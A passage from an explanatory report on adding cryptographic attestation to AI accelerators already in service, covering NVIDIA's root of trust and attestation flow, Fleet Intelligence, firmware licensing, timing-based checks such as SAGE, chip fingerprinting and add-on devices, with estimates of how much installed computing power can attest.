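# Moving existing AI hardware to attested compute: retrofits, costs, timelines and civil liberties

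## What is attested AI compute, and why are older chips a problem?

Attested AI compute is AI hardware that can give an outsider cryptographic proof of what it is and what low-level code it runs. Some proposed designs would also prove where the hardware is or what work it has done. The technique comes from computer security, where a hospital's server might refuse to send patient records to a machine in an unknown state. Governments are interested because the most capable AI systems depend on large numbers of specialised chips, so checking the chips would let a government check some of what people do with them. Manufacturers had sold millions of those chips before anyone made such proof a condition of owning them, and many of the chips can supply only part of it, while some can supply none.

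### Accelerators, firmware and the root of trust

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells to data centres; Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. An accelerator sits in a server beside an ordinary processor, which runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerator. The accelerator also contains several small control processors that run firmware, the low-level code that starts the chip and controls its basic functions. Whoever controls the firmware can also control what the chip reports about itself, so a report can be trusted only if there is part of the chip that the owner cannot alter.

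Engineers call that part the root of trust. It consists of a secret key that the manufacturer sets in the silicon and a small piece of start-up code that nobody can alter afterwards. During production of the H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses on each chip, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a reconstruction by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, gives this description. The researchers pieced much of it together from patents and intercepted traffic between the chip and its drivers, because NVIDIA has left many details unpublished. An outsider who relies on this root of trust is therefore partly relying on NVIDIA's word.

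NVIDIA built these features for confidential computing, which isolates data and code in use from the machine's owner or operator. A company might use it to run its own model on a rented GPU without letting the cloud provider's administrators copy the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the arrangement on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine, and the main processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. The link to the GPU and the links between GPUs are also encrypted, so prompts, outputs and model weights stay hidden from the operator. This encryption would be useless if the GPU were counterfeit or its firmware had been tampered with, so the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation checks rule this out.

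### One attestation, step by step

An attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity and the firmware or software it runs. The standard vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. An attester produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to hand over data. Writers on AI governance more often speak of a prover, who operates the hardware and makes a claim about it, and a verifier, who checks the claim.

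NVIDIA runs a verifier as a cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Gu and colleagues traced the process on an H100 with a verifier inside the customer's own virtual machine, and *EnclaveX* (2026), which concerns a platform for confidential AI, gives a matching account. With NRAS the same evidence goes to NVIDIA's servers instead. Slightly simplified, the sequence runs as follows:

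1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU. The GPU has to include this number in its report, so an operator cannot save a good report one day and replay it the next.
2. The GPU gathers its measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one bit of the measured code changes. An H100's report holds 64 measurement records. By NVIDIA's list, measurements cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the chip's state as it started, and some of its settings while it runs.
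3. The GPU signs the report. It does not use the Device Identity Key for this directly. During start-up it mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the Attestation Key, and it uses the Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for that second key. Altered firmware therefore leads to a different Attestation Key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of five certificates from the Attestation Key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and it asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
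5. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and fetches the reference measurements for those versions. These are the published fingerprints of approved firmware, which NVIDIA generates along with each build and distributes in signed files. The verifier compares each record in the report with the allowed values.
6. A single mismatch means failure. If everything agrees the GPU passes, and NRAS returns the result as a signed token that other software can check. The customer can then switch the GPU into its ready state and send it confidential work.

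A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that its firmware matches what NVIDIA released, though that firmware may still have security holes. The result doesn't cover the rest of the server. In Intel's scheme for machines that pair its processors with NVIDIA GPUs, for example, one service verifies the processor and NRAS separately verifies the GPU.

Attestation also has a threat model, a list of the attacks it is supposed to withstand, and the one behind confidential computing suits a cloud customer better than a government. Gu and colleagues note that it assumes a hostile operator who controls the host machine and may even swap or reflash the GPU. It excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the circuits inside. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine will be available, so an operator can always switch the GPU off. A customer who gets no valid report can withhold their data,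 but an export-control officer who gets no report learns very little, because they can't tell remotely whether the chip was smuggled or a network cable broke.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who discuss chip monitoring often use "attestation" for any proof a chip might supply, including proof of which chip it is, what firmware it runs, where it is, and what work it did. Ordinary attestation covers only identity and firmware.

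NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the reference page for its attestation service's output, lists 31 fields for each GPU in version 3.0. They include the hardware model, a unique device identifier, the driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. Most of the others record whether a check succeeded, such as whether the nonce matched or a certificate was still valid. The closest any field comes to describing the wider system is an optional list of the GPU's connections to the switches that join it to other GPUs. No field records the GPU's location or what it has computed.

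A genuine H100 with approved firmware would thus pass attestation in Shenzhen just as it would in Virginia. NVIDIA's attestation in general gives strong evidence of identity and firmware but none of the machine's physical location, as Alpay and Alpay (2026) note in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. According to its privacy notice for NRAS, NVIDIA does collect the internet address from which a request arrives, but an operator can route the connection through another country. Proving location therefore requires an added mechanism. NVIDIA has developed one that estimates a chip's position from the delay in its communication with the company's servers, according to a Reuters story published in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

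The claim about work is harder still to verify. A GPU with a perfect report may be training a large model, answering chatbot queries or sitting idle. Confidential computing provides part of the evidence, because the main processor's signed report includes a fingerprint of the software loaded into the virtual machine at launch. A verifier who already knows that fingerprint can tell which program started, but not how long it ran, on what data, or how many operations it performed. Confidential computing is also designed to keep outsiders from seeing the work, so a regulator who used it to learn about training runs would be using it for nearly the opposite of its purpose. Proposals for workload evidence therefore tend to add new mechanisms, either inside future chips or around existing ones.

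Claims about a chip's location or workload still depend on proving its identity. A fast reply to a timing signal shows that some device is nearby, but only a key that never leaves the chip shows which device it is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, makes a common argument for location checks, that they would simply extend the remote attestation already present in modern GPUs. This is a reasonable description for GPUs that have attestation, but it doesn't apply to a GPU that has no key to sign a reply with.

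### Who wants attested compute

Cloud customers were asking for attested compute before governments were. As Alpay and Alpay put it, a tenant who rents a GPU sees a model name, a region and a price, and must decide whether the chip is the advertised one, whether the job has moved to another chip, and whether the machine is in the country named in the contract. The owner of a valuable AI model has a related concern, and Birkholz and colleagues describe a service that withholds the model's decryption key until the device that will run the model has passed attestation.

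Export-control enforcement is now the most active use of attestation. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, and its officials want to know whether chips sold to other countries have stayed there. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for monitoring large numbers of chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that the Commerce Department uses its records in audits. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require some means of verifying where exported chips are. The bill would accept facility inspections, "company attestations" or location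 signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company attestation is a firm's declaration, not a cryptographic proof.

Domestic regulators mostly want claims about the work a chip has done. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that no regulator in the EU, the US or the UK has an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report. Attestation of a chip's identity and firmware could at most establish that a future meter on the chip was genuine, so it would not give regulators a way to check those figures.

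International agreements would need the strongest evidence, because it would have to convince a government that another government, with its own intelligence services and chip engineers, had not faked it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer or state that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat too, and that verifiable evidence could remove that reason. Their report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, came from a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use and found that those a treaty needs most, such as counters that record a chip's total computation, are among the least mature.

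### When a chip counts as legacy

These groups need different proofs, so a chip's age does not determine whether it is adequate. For policy purposes, a legacy accelerator is a chip already in service that cannot produce the attestation a given rule or agreement requires. A chip can therefore be legacy under one rule but not under another.

The H100, for example, counts as modern for a cloud customer who wants proof of identity and firmware, because it can go through the whole sequence above. But NVIDIA states that Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper GPUs and supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, so the H100, a Hopper GPU, would be legacy under a rule that relied on that tool's attestation. Under a treaty that required a trustworthy count of every chip's operations, even a new Blackwell GPU would be legacy, because nobody has yet built a working meter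 that provides such a count.

The V100, from NVIDIA's older Volta generation, authenticates its firmware as it starts, which protects the owner against corrupted code. But according to NVIDIA, the on-die root of trust and the ability to attest to the start-up process arrived only with Hopper, so the V100 cannot give an outsider credible evidence that its firmware passed the check.

A rule can also be loose enough that no chip counts as legacy. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version of the act a House committee passed in March 2026 counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism". If the Commerce Department chose that option, a chip with no attestation could comply if auditors found it in the right place. Other chips only appear to be legacy. Alpay and Alpay found that many rented GPUs give the tenant no way to get an attestation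 report. If the chip can produce one but the provider hasn't made it available, changing the contract may be enough.

For the rest, NVIDIA can send new firmware years after selling a chip, but it set the fused secret during manufacture. A key downloaded later has to pass through a machine that the operator controls. Unless the chip already holds another secret to protect it, the operator can copy the key and sign false reports. This limits any retrofit, meaning a capability added to hardware already sold, whether through software, firmware or equipment placed around it. If older chips were exempt, an operator could show the verifier a few thousand compliant new GPUs and do undeclared work on the old ones.

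## What can the accelerators now in service already prove?

At the end of 2025, NVIDIA chips that can attest to their identity and firmware made up roughly three-fifths of the world's AI computing power. That figure includes every chip that could produce a signed report if its owner set up the right firmware, operating mode and, in some cases, host processor. Far fewer actually produce one. It is unclear whether an outsider could get a report from other makers' chips.

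### NVIDIA's chips, generation by generation

NVIDIA dates its on-die root of trust to Hopper. By that account, the A100, the flagship of the earlier Ampere generation, has no protected key to sign a report that an outsider could trust, like the V100. A100s are still in use, though. According to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, version 1.4 of the monitoring tool added the A100, along with the L40 and L40S from the Ada Lovelace generation, all of which it had previously rejected as unqualified. The tool now monitors them but does not attest them.

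NVIDIA's Hopper chips can sign reports in confidential-computing mode. In August 2025, this required a server with a recent Linux kernel and a main processor that supported Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the features that encrypt a virtual machine's memory, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's trusted-computing software, NVIDIA (2025). An H100 or H200 also needed firmware version 1.8.0 or later. The notes give minimum firmware versions for the H800 and H20 as well, so the feature extends to the reduced models that NVIDIA made for China.

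In the basic form of this mode, each confidential virtual machine gets one GPU. A variant called Protected PCIe, which exists only for Hopper, gives a single virtual machine eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. It encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the main processor but not traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA supported it only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers.

Operators have reasons to leave both forms off. Neither works with GPUDirect RDMA, which large training clusters use to move data between servers by letting network cards read and write GPU memory directly. Also, according to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, operators who use these features with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot count on support for downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier.

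The host processor matters because the GPU protects only its own part of the work. The confidential virtual machine on the host processor establishes trust in the GPU and manages the encrypted channel to it (Intel, 2026). Intel's service will also verify a GPU alone, but Intel warns that this is not a complete confidential-computing solution. The GPU's report alone might satisfy a regulator who only wants to know which GPU is in a server and what firmware it runs, but it would not satisfy a hospital sending patient records.

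Blackwell supports the same kind of attestation. The August 2025 release notes required firmware 1.2.0 for the B200, with an Intel or AMD host. But buyers mostly deploy Blackwell GPUs in GB200 and GB300 systems, where each pair of GPUs shares one of NVIDIA's own Grace processors, according to *Methodology*, the research organisation Epoch AI's explanation of how it estimates chip sales. The release notes list no configuration with a Grace host, so confidential-computing mode was not supported on the typical Blackwell GPU in August 2025. Support may have widened since. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from 2026, describes encrypted links between several GPUs, while the August 2025 release allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine.

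Vera Rubin, the newest generation, also supports attestation but is still rare. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA has started shipping the chips but had recognised no revenue from them by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

### Why Hopper can attest in one setting but not in another

NVIDIA's documents appear to contradict each other about attestation on Hopper GPUs. *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes attestation as identical on Hopper and Blackwell, with the same software and output. But *RPM Installation*, NVIDIA's set-up guide for Fleet Intelligence, limits attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs, with Hopper supported only without attestation.

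The documents are consistent because they cover different operating modes. The example concerns confidential computing, while the set-up guide specifies that Fleet Intelligence attests systems with confidential-computing mode off. An H100 can therefore sign a report for a customer who rents it in confidential mode. If the same H100 runs in an ordinary server with the mode off, Fleet Intelligence will record its temperature and driver version but collect no signed evidence from it.

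*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used Hopper chips in December 2025. It also lists xAI's Colossus fleet as having 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200 chips in June 2025. If that fleet had run Fleet Intelligence with confidential-computing mode off, the tool could have attested only the GB200s, which were 13% of the chips and less than 30% of the computing power.

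The set-up guide gives no reason for the cut-off. It may reflect a limit in Hopper's hardware, or NVIDIA may have chosen not to build the feature for an older product. The difference matters for a retrofit because NVIDIA could reverse that choice for chips it has already sold.

Conversely, Fleet Intelligence does not attest a Blackwell GPU in confidential-computing mode, so the customer's virtual machine would have to request the report. A cloud company that rents out some of its GPUs in confidential mode therefore can't get a complete set of attestations from Fleet Intelligence alone.

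### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence depends on an agent, a small program that the operator installs on each GPU server. NVIDIA offers the service free to owners, operators and cloud tenants, and publishes the agent's source code so they can check what it sends. The agent only reads data and does not change the machine's settings.

The agent records each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and hardware errors, as well as the server's processor, memory, disk and network use (NVIDIA, 2026). According to NVIDIA's *Usage* guide, it also records details of the machine itself, including its operating system, driver version, network interfaces and a unique identifier. These data show how heavily a GPU is being used, but don't identify the computation it is running.

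According to NVIDIA's *Configuration* guide, the agent by default sends health data every minute, updates its inventory every hour and runs attestation every 24 hours. NRAS verifies the evidence, and the operator sees the result on a dashboard. A pass describes the GPU at the moment of the check, so with the default settings the evidence may be almost a day old. The operator can shorten the attestation interval to five minutes or request a check at any time.

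The operator can also turn attestation off with one setting or remove the server's enrolment with one command. This was reasonable for the service NVIDIA first announced, which was optional and came with an assurance that the company's GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. It is less suitable for compliance, now that NVIDIA requires foreign cloud companies to use the tool. An outsider who relies on the tool would need a rule for what happens when a server stops reporting.

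Most of the data also lack the chip's signature. Utilisation and temperature figures reach NVIDIA through software on a machine that the operator controls, and only the attestation result depends on a key inside the GPU. Since version 1.5, an operator can request an inventory report with NVIDIA's digital signature. The signature proves that the report came from NVIDIA's service, but it doesn't prove that the operator's data are accurate. For a Hopper GPU with confidential-computing mode off, every entry in the report depends on the operator's software.

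### AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei

NVIDIA's verifier has no reference measurements for other companies' chips. An AMD Instinct GPU, a Google TPU, an Amazon Trainium chip or a Huawei Ascend chip would need its own protected key, published measurements and a verifier that outsiders can use. It is unconfirmed whether any of them has all three, so an estimate should count them as unknown, not incapable.

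Even if TPUs and Trainium chips can produce signed reports, those reports might be harder to rely on than ones from NVIDIA's GPUs. Google designs its TPUs and runs many of them in its own data centres, both for itself and for cloud customers such as Anthropic. Amazon does much the same with Trainium. If Google set the secret key in a TPU and also operated it, a signed report would amount to Google's statement about its own hardware. That may be enough for a cloud customer who already trusts Google with its data, but a regulator checking Google would want independent reason to believe that the company had not issued keys to imitation devices. NVIDIA's GPUs mostly belong to other firms, so NVIDIA has less reason to help the operator cheat.

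Huawei's chips raise this problem between countries, because an American verifier would have to trust a key set by Huawei, just as a Chinese verifier would have to trust one set by NVIDIA.

### How much of the installed base can attest?

Chipmakers rarely publish sales by model, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, prices, company statements and analysts' reports. NVIDIA's sales are the best documented. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates are fairly close, at 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

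| Chips | Protected device key | What they can attest | Host, firmware and mode | Estimated quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Volta (V100) | No | Nothing an outsider can rely on | None would suffice | Mostly sold before Epoch AI's count begins in 2022 |
| NVIDIA Ampere (A100) | No | Nothing an outsider can rely on; Fleet Intelligence only monitors them | None would suffice | 215,000 sold in the third quarter of 2022 |
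| NVIDIA Ada Lovelace (L40, L40S) | Unconfirmed | Nothing through Fleet Intelligence, which only monitors them | Unconfirmed | No separate estimate |
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | Yes | Identity and firmware | Confidential-computing or Protected PCIe mode; Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP host; firmware 1.8.0 for H100 and H200 | 4 million outside China by October 2025 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | Identity and firmware | Mode on: Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP host, firmware 1.2.0 for B200. Mode off: Fleet Intelligence agent on an x86 or Arm server | 3 million outside China by October 2025 |
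| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Yes | Identity and firmware | Mode off: Fleet Intelligence agent. Mode on: requirements unconfirmed | Shipments have only recently begun |
| AMD Instinct | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Computing power equal to 226,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025 |
| Google TPU | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | About 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 1.4 million by February 2026 |
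| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | About 1.25 million in 2024 and 2025 |

Counting chips gives too much weight to weak ones, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. An A100 counts as about 0.32 and a Trainium2 as about 0.67. The makers that Epoch AI tracks had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

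Hopper accounts for a little over 4 million H100-equivalents. IFP estimated that Hopper would make up slightly over a third of the combined computing power of Hopper and Blackwell at the end of 2025, so the two together come to about 12 million and Blackwell alone to about 8 million. About 60% of the total could therefore attest in some mode, and about 40%, the Blackwell share, could do so with confidential-computing mode off. This is consistent with NVIDIA's share of recent sales, which Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts at 65.5% of the roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

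The A100 hardly affects the result. NVIDIA's entire computing revenue in the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion. Even if all of it came from A100s, at the $12,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, that would be about 940,000 chips, equivalent to only 300,000 H100s. A100s from other years would raise that number, but probably not by enough to matter. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about chips from other makers, above all Google. If all of those chips support attestation, the capable share would be close to 100%.

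These figures are already old, because quarterly sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the first three quarters of 2026 would have added about 22 million H100-equivalents, more than all earlier sales combined. If NVIDIA kept its share and sold almost only Blackwell, the capable share would still be a little over 60%, but the share that can attest with confidential-computing mode off would have risen to just over half. This is a rough extrapolation. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be off by half in either direction, and its totals include chips that buyers haven't yet installed and some they have since retired.

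### Capable is not the same as switched on

Switching on attestation for a Blackwell server with confidential-computing mode off may require little more than installing the agent and enrolling the server. A Hopper server may need new firmware, a different host processor and a change of operating mode that removes features its users depend on. The 60% figure counts both kinds of server as capable.

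The number of GPUs that run in confidential-computing mode is unknown. A partial figure comes from Stanciuc, who reported in late November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that NVIDIA had shipped outside China by October 2025, and including later shipments would lower the proportion. Some of the 100,000 are presumably Hoppers or A100s, which the tool monitors without attesting. Probably only a very small minority of chips now regularly send NVIDIA signed evidence through this tool, though NVIDIA's new requirement should increase the number.

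A chip's attestation report is useful only while NVIDIA supports the checks behind it. Intel's service can use a locally deployed NVIDIA verifier instead of sending the GPU's evidence to NRAS, but that verifier still fetches reference measurements and certificate status from NVIDIA. In a sample result that Intel published in June 2026, the GPU's certificate runs until 9999, but the certificates behind the driver and firmware measurements expire in late 2027. NVIDIA will presumably have to keep renewing such certificates as long as anyone wants to attest older chips. Flaws that researchers find in attestation hardware can also turn a trusted chip into a legacy one.

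## What can software and firmware updates add to an older chip?

Updates can add much more to a chip that already holds a protected key, such as an H100, than to one that doesn't, such as an A100. New firmware could make an H100 report more about itself, or stop working when it has no licence. On the A100, researchers have used a timed calculation to check which program the chip is running, and protected its data with a separate device that has its own key. Neither method can prove which individual A100 is being used.

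### Firmware that makes a chip ask for a licence

The most ambitious proposal for a firmware update is offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues describe the licences as temporary passwords, each of which unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until the owner obtains another licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that could reach chips already sold. Each licence is a small file with a device number, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and a regulator's digital signature. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip that runs at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second. The chip would handle it as follows:

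1. At start-up, the chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware, and refuses to start if not.
2. The firmware looks for a licence. It checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the device number is its own, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has already used.
3. If the licence is valid, the chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally.
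4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

This works only if the chip already has a check on firmware signatures, protection against a return to older firmware, and some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie infers from an NVIDIA product brief that the H100 has all three, but the brief gives no figure for free protected memory. If the chip records licences by burning spare fuses, it may have only tens or hundreds of bits available. With 100 bits and one bit per licence, a chip could use a new licence about every 18 days for five years. It would also lose any unused allowance whenever it powered off, so each restart would use up a licence. Longer licences would require fewer bits, but a regulator would then have to wait longer to halt the chips in an emergency.

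The list does not include a secret key, because the chip checks the regulator's signature with a public key. Some chips that cannot attest might therefore still be able to enforce a licence. The V100, for example, authenticates its firmware, though it is unconfirmed whether it has the other two features. But a V100 could not prove to the regulator that it had installed the licensing firmware.

The most important key is the manufacturer's firmware signing key. An H100 starts only with firmware signed by NVIDIA, so no government can write a licensing update for it without NVIDIA's cooperation. The firmware also contains the regulator's public key, so NVIDIA could sign a new version that accepts another party's licences instead. Anyone who stole the signing key could produce firmware that ignores licences and still runs on the chips. If NVIDIA signed a version with a security hole, owners could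 keep running that version on any chip not yet locked to a later one.

### What happens if the owner refuses

An owner who ignores the update keeps a chip that runs without licences. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install it or make it a condition of buying more chips, and that manufacturers could tie it to the warranty. These measures would work on a large cloud company but would have little effect on a smuggler, who has no warranty and buys through other channels. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that future chips stop working unless they receive new firmware regularly, for instance every three months. This requires an extra processor beside the chip, which older accelerators lack.

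An owner might also install the update and later try to restore the old firmware. The old firmware still carries a valid NVIDIA signature, so the signature check alone would not prevent this. A counter that only moves upwards prevents it by recording the lowest firmware version the chip will accept. Someone has to advance the counter after the update, and the regulator needs evidence that this happened. An H100 could include the counter's value in its signed attestation report, if necessary as a new field. If a chip has no attestation, the regulator would have to inspect the chip or take the owner's word.

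Licensing supports only a weak claim about the work a chip has done. It limits how long the chip can run, but a cycle count does not show what the chip computed. The chip still needs attestation to prove its identity and firmware. Licensing does not show where the chip is either, although according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, NVIDIA would also need only a firmware update to make chips answer timing signals.

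The design would probably hold against owners without a hardware laboratory. Petrie expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) still calls firmware the fastest route, but warns that a sophisticated attacker could target a single point of failure and proposes thousands of separate off-switches in new chips instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends adapting the H100's security features so that a smuggled chip disables itself, but expects this only to reduce the number of working smuggled chips. A treaty would also need random inspections unless the chip is tamper-proof, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which counts even switching off an optional firmware check as tampering.

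Owners might more readily accept an update that only reports how a chip is used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that developers could run their work in confidential-computing mode and share the logs with auditors. This would be fairly quick to deploy and would support a developer's claim about what work it ran, but it would not stop the owner from using the same chips for something else.

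### SAGE: trusting a chip because it answers on time

A chip with no secret key cannot sign a convincing report, but its software can still be checked by timing a calculation. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to check programs on an NVIDIA A100. A test program occupies the whole GPU while it computes a checksum of its own code. If an attacker alters the program, the checksum comes out wrong. If the attacker adds instructions that fake the right checksum, the answer arrives late, because the GPU has no idle capacity for the extra work.

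The verifier is a program on the same server. It runs in an SGX enclave, an area of an Intel processor that the operating system cannot read or change. One check goes as follows:

1. The enclave sends a random challenge to each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors and starts a timer.
2. The GPU's threads use the challenges to pick unpredictable places in the program's code. They read the code there and mix it into the checksum with alternating shifts and additions, so that doing the steps in another order gives another result.
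3. They also mix in the address they are reading from. In the full design, the program rewrites one of its own instructions in every round, using the current checksum. An attacker who ran an altered program while computing the checksum over a clean copy would have to make these changes in both, which takes time.
4. The GPU combines the threads' results into one checksum. The enclave accepts it only if it is correct and arrives before the deadline.
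5. The GPU and the enclave use the checksum as a short-lived secret while they agree on an encryption key. The GPU then hashes the user's program, the enclave compares the hash with the expected one, and the program runs.

The best version of the check kept the A100 at 99% of its peak performance and took 0.4941 seconds on average. Ivanov and colleagues calculated a deadline of 0.4964 seconds and then added a single do-nothing instruction to the loop. The altered program took at least 0.4966 seconds, missing the deadline by as little as 0.2 milliseconds.

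The user's program ran at its normal speed after the check. The check itself took about 760 million clock cycles, three and a half times as long as the larger of the two matrix multiplications in the test. This would be negligible for a job of several hours. The verifier also has to compute the correct checksum itself, which took the Intel processor 102 seconds.

Those timings come from a version without the self-rewriting instructions. When Ivanov and colleagues added them, the GPU repeatedly had to wait for fresh code and fell to 75% of its peak, which left an attacker some room to hide extra work. An additional inner loop brought the GPU back to 100%, but the Intel processor then needed 39 minutes to compute the expected answer, which they considered impractical. No version combined quick verification, a fully loaded GPU and protection against the copying attack. The researchers believe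 that GPU manufacturers, who know the hardware in detail, could do better.

SAGE's assumptions suit a cloud customer better than a regulator. It assumes that an attacker may control the operating system but cannot attack the GPU's silicon. The verifier must know the GPU's exact model and clock speed, and the server must not have a faster GPU free to compute the answer instead. The enclave also relies on NVIDIA's driver, which runs outside it. An owner who wanted to deceive a regulator could raise the clock speed, add a hidden GPU or alter the driver.

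SAGE still depends on a manufacturer's secret. An outsider can trust the enclave only because the Intel processor attests to it, so SAGE moves the root of trust from the GPU to that processor. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's enclave technology.

If its assumptions hold, SAGE shows that a particular program ran unaltered on a GPU of a known type, which is useful evidence about what work was done. The checksum does not cover the firmware on the GPU's control processors, and SAGE does not identify the individual GPU or locate the server. It installs nothing permanent, so the owner has nothing to roll back. But the owner can refuse the check, or pass it for a declared job and later use the GPU for something else.

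### Later attempts to do without a key

Later work has improved parts of this approach, but its main limits remain. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, criticise earlier timing schemes because nobody had proved how much work an attacker could hide in them. Their system uses a calculation with a proven minimum running time and memory use, and it detected malware as small as one instruction. They tested it on a small ARM board, where checking 192 kilobytes of memory took about ten seconds, and their verifier has physical possession of the device. It is not known whether the method would work on a data-centre GPU.

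Other researchers have tried to identify individual chips by tiny manufacturing differences. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) made the parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter and recorded the order in which they succeeded. Across 24 H200s, one run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. Alpay and Alpay instead measured delays between a GPU's processing units and its memory. Their method distinguished a V100, an H200 and a B200 by type, so it works even on a chip with no device key. Their test of individual identity is less convincing because it compared two different products rather than two copies of the same one.

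A chip's fingerprint doesn't verify its firmware, and an operator can refuse to run the test. Tee and Happel's scheme also requires someone to record each chip's responses before the chip is sold. They leave open whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to answer in its place.

To check whether a GPU is busy with other work, Monfared and colleagues send it timed puzzles, such as large matrix multiplications, and treat slow answers as a sign that it is. They describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proofs. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) uses the GPU itself to compute a fingerprint of an AI model. This works on current hardware, but hardware attestation of the result must wait for TDX Connect, Intel's system for linking protected virtual machines to compatible accelerators.

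### ccAI: a trusted device between host and accelerator

If an older accelerator has no key, a device installed beside it can have one. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a device, built for cloud customers who want confidential computing on chips that lack it. This approach requires installing hardware in the server, not just updating software, but the accelerator, its driver and the customer's programs stay unchanged.

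The device sits on the PCIe connection, the standard link between a server's main processor and its add-in cards. A small software module in the customer's protected virtual machine encrypts data before it leaves. The device decrypts the data, checks that nobody has altered it and passes it to the accelerator. It encrypts the results on the way back. It also blocks traffic from unauthorised senders, checks commands for tampering and lets harmless signals through. When a job ends, it resets the accelerator to clear its memory.

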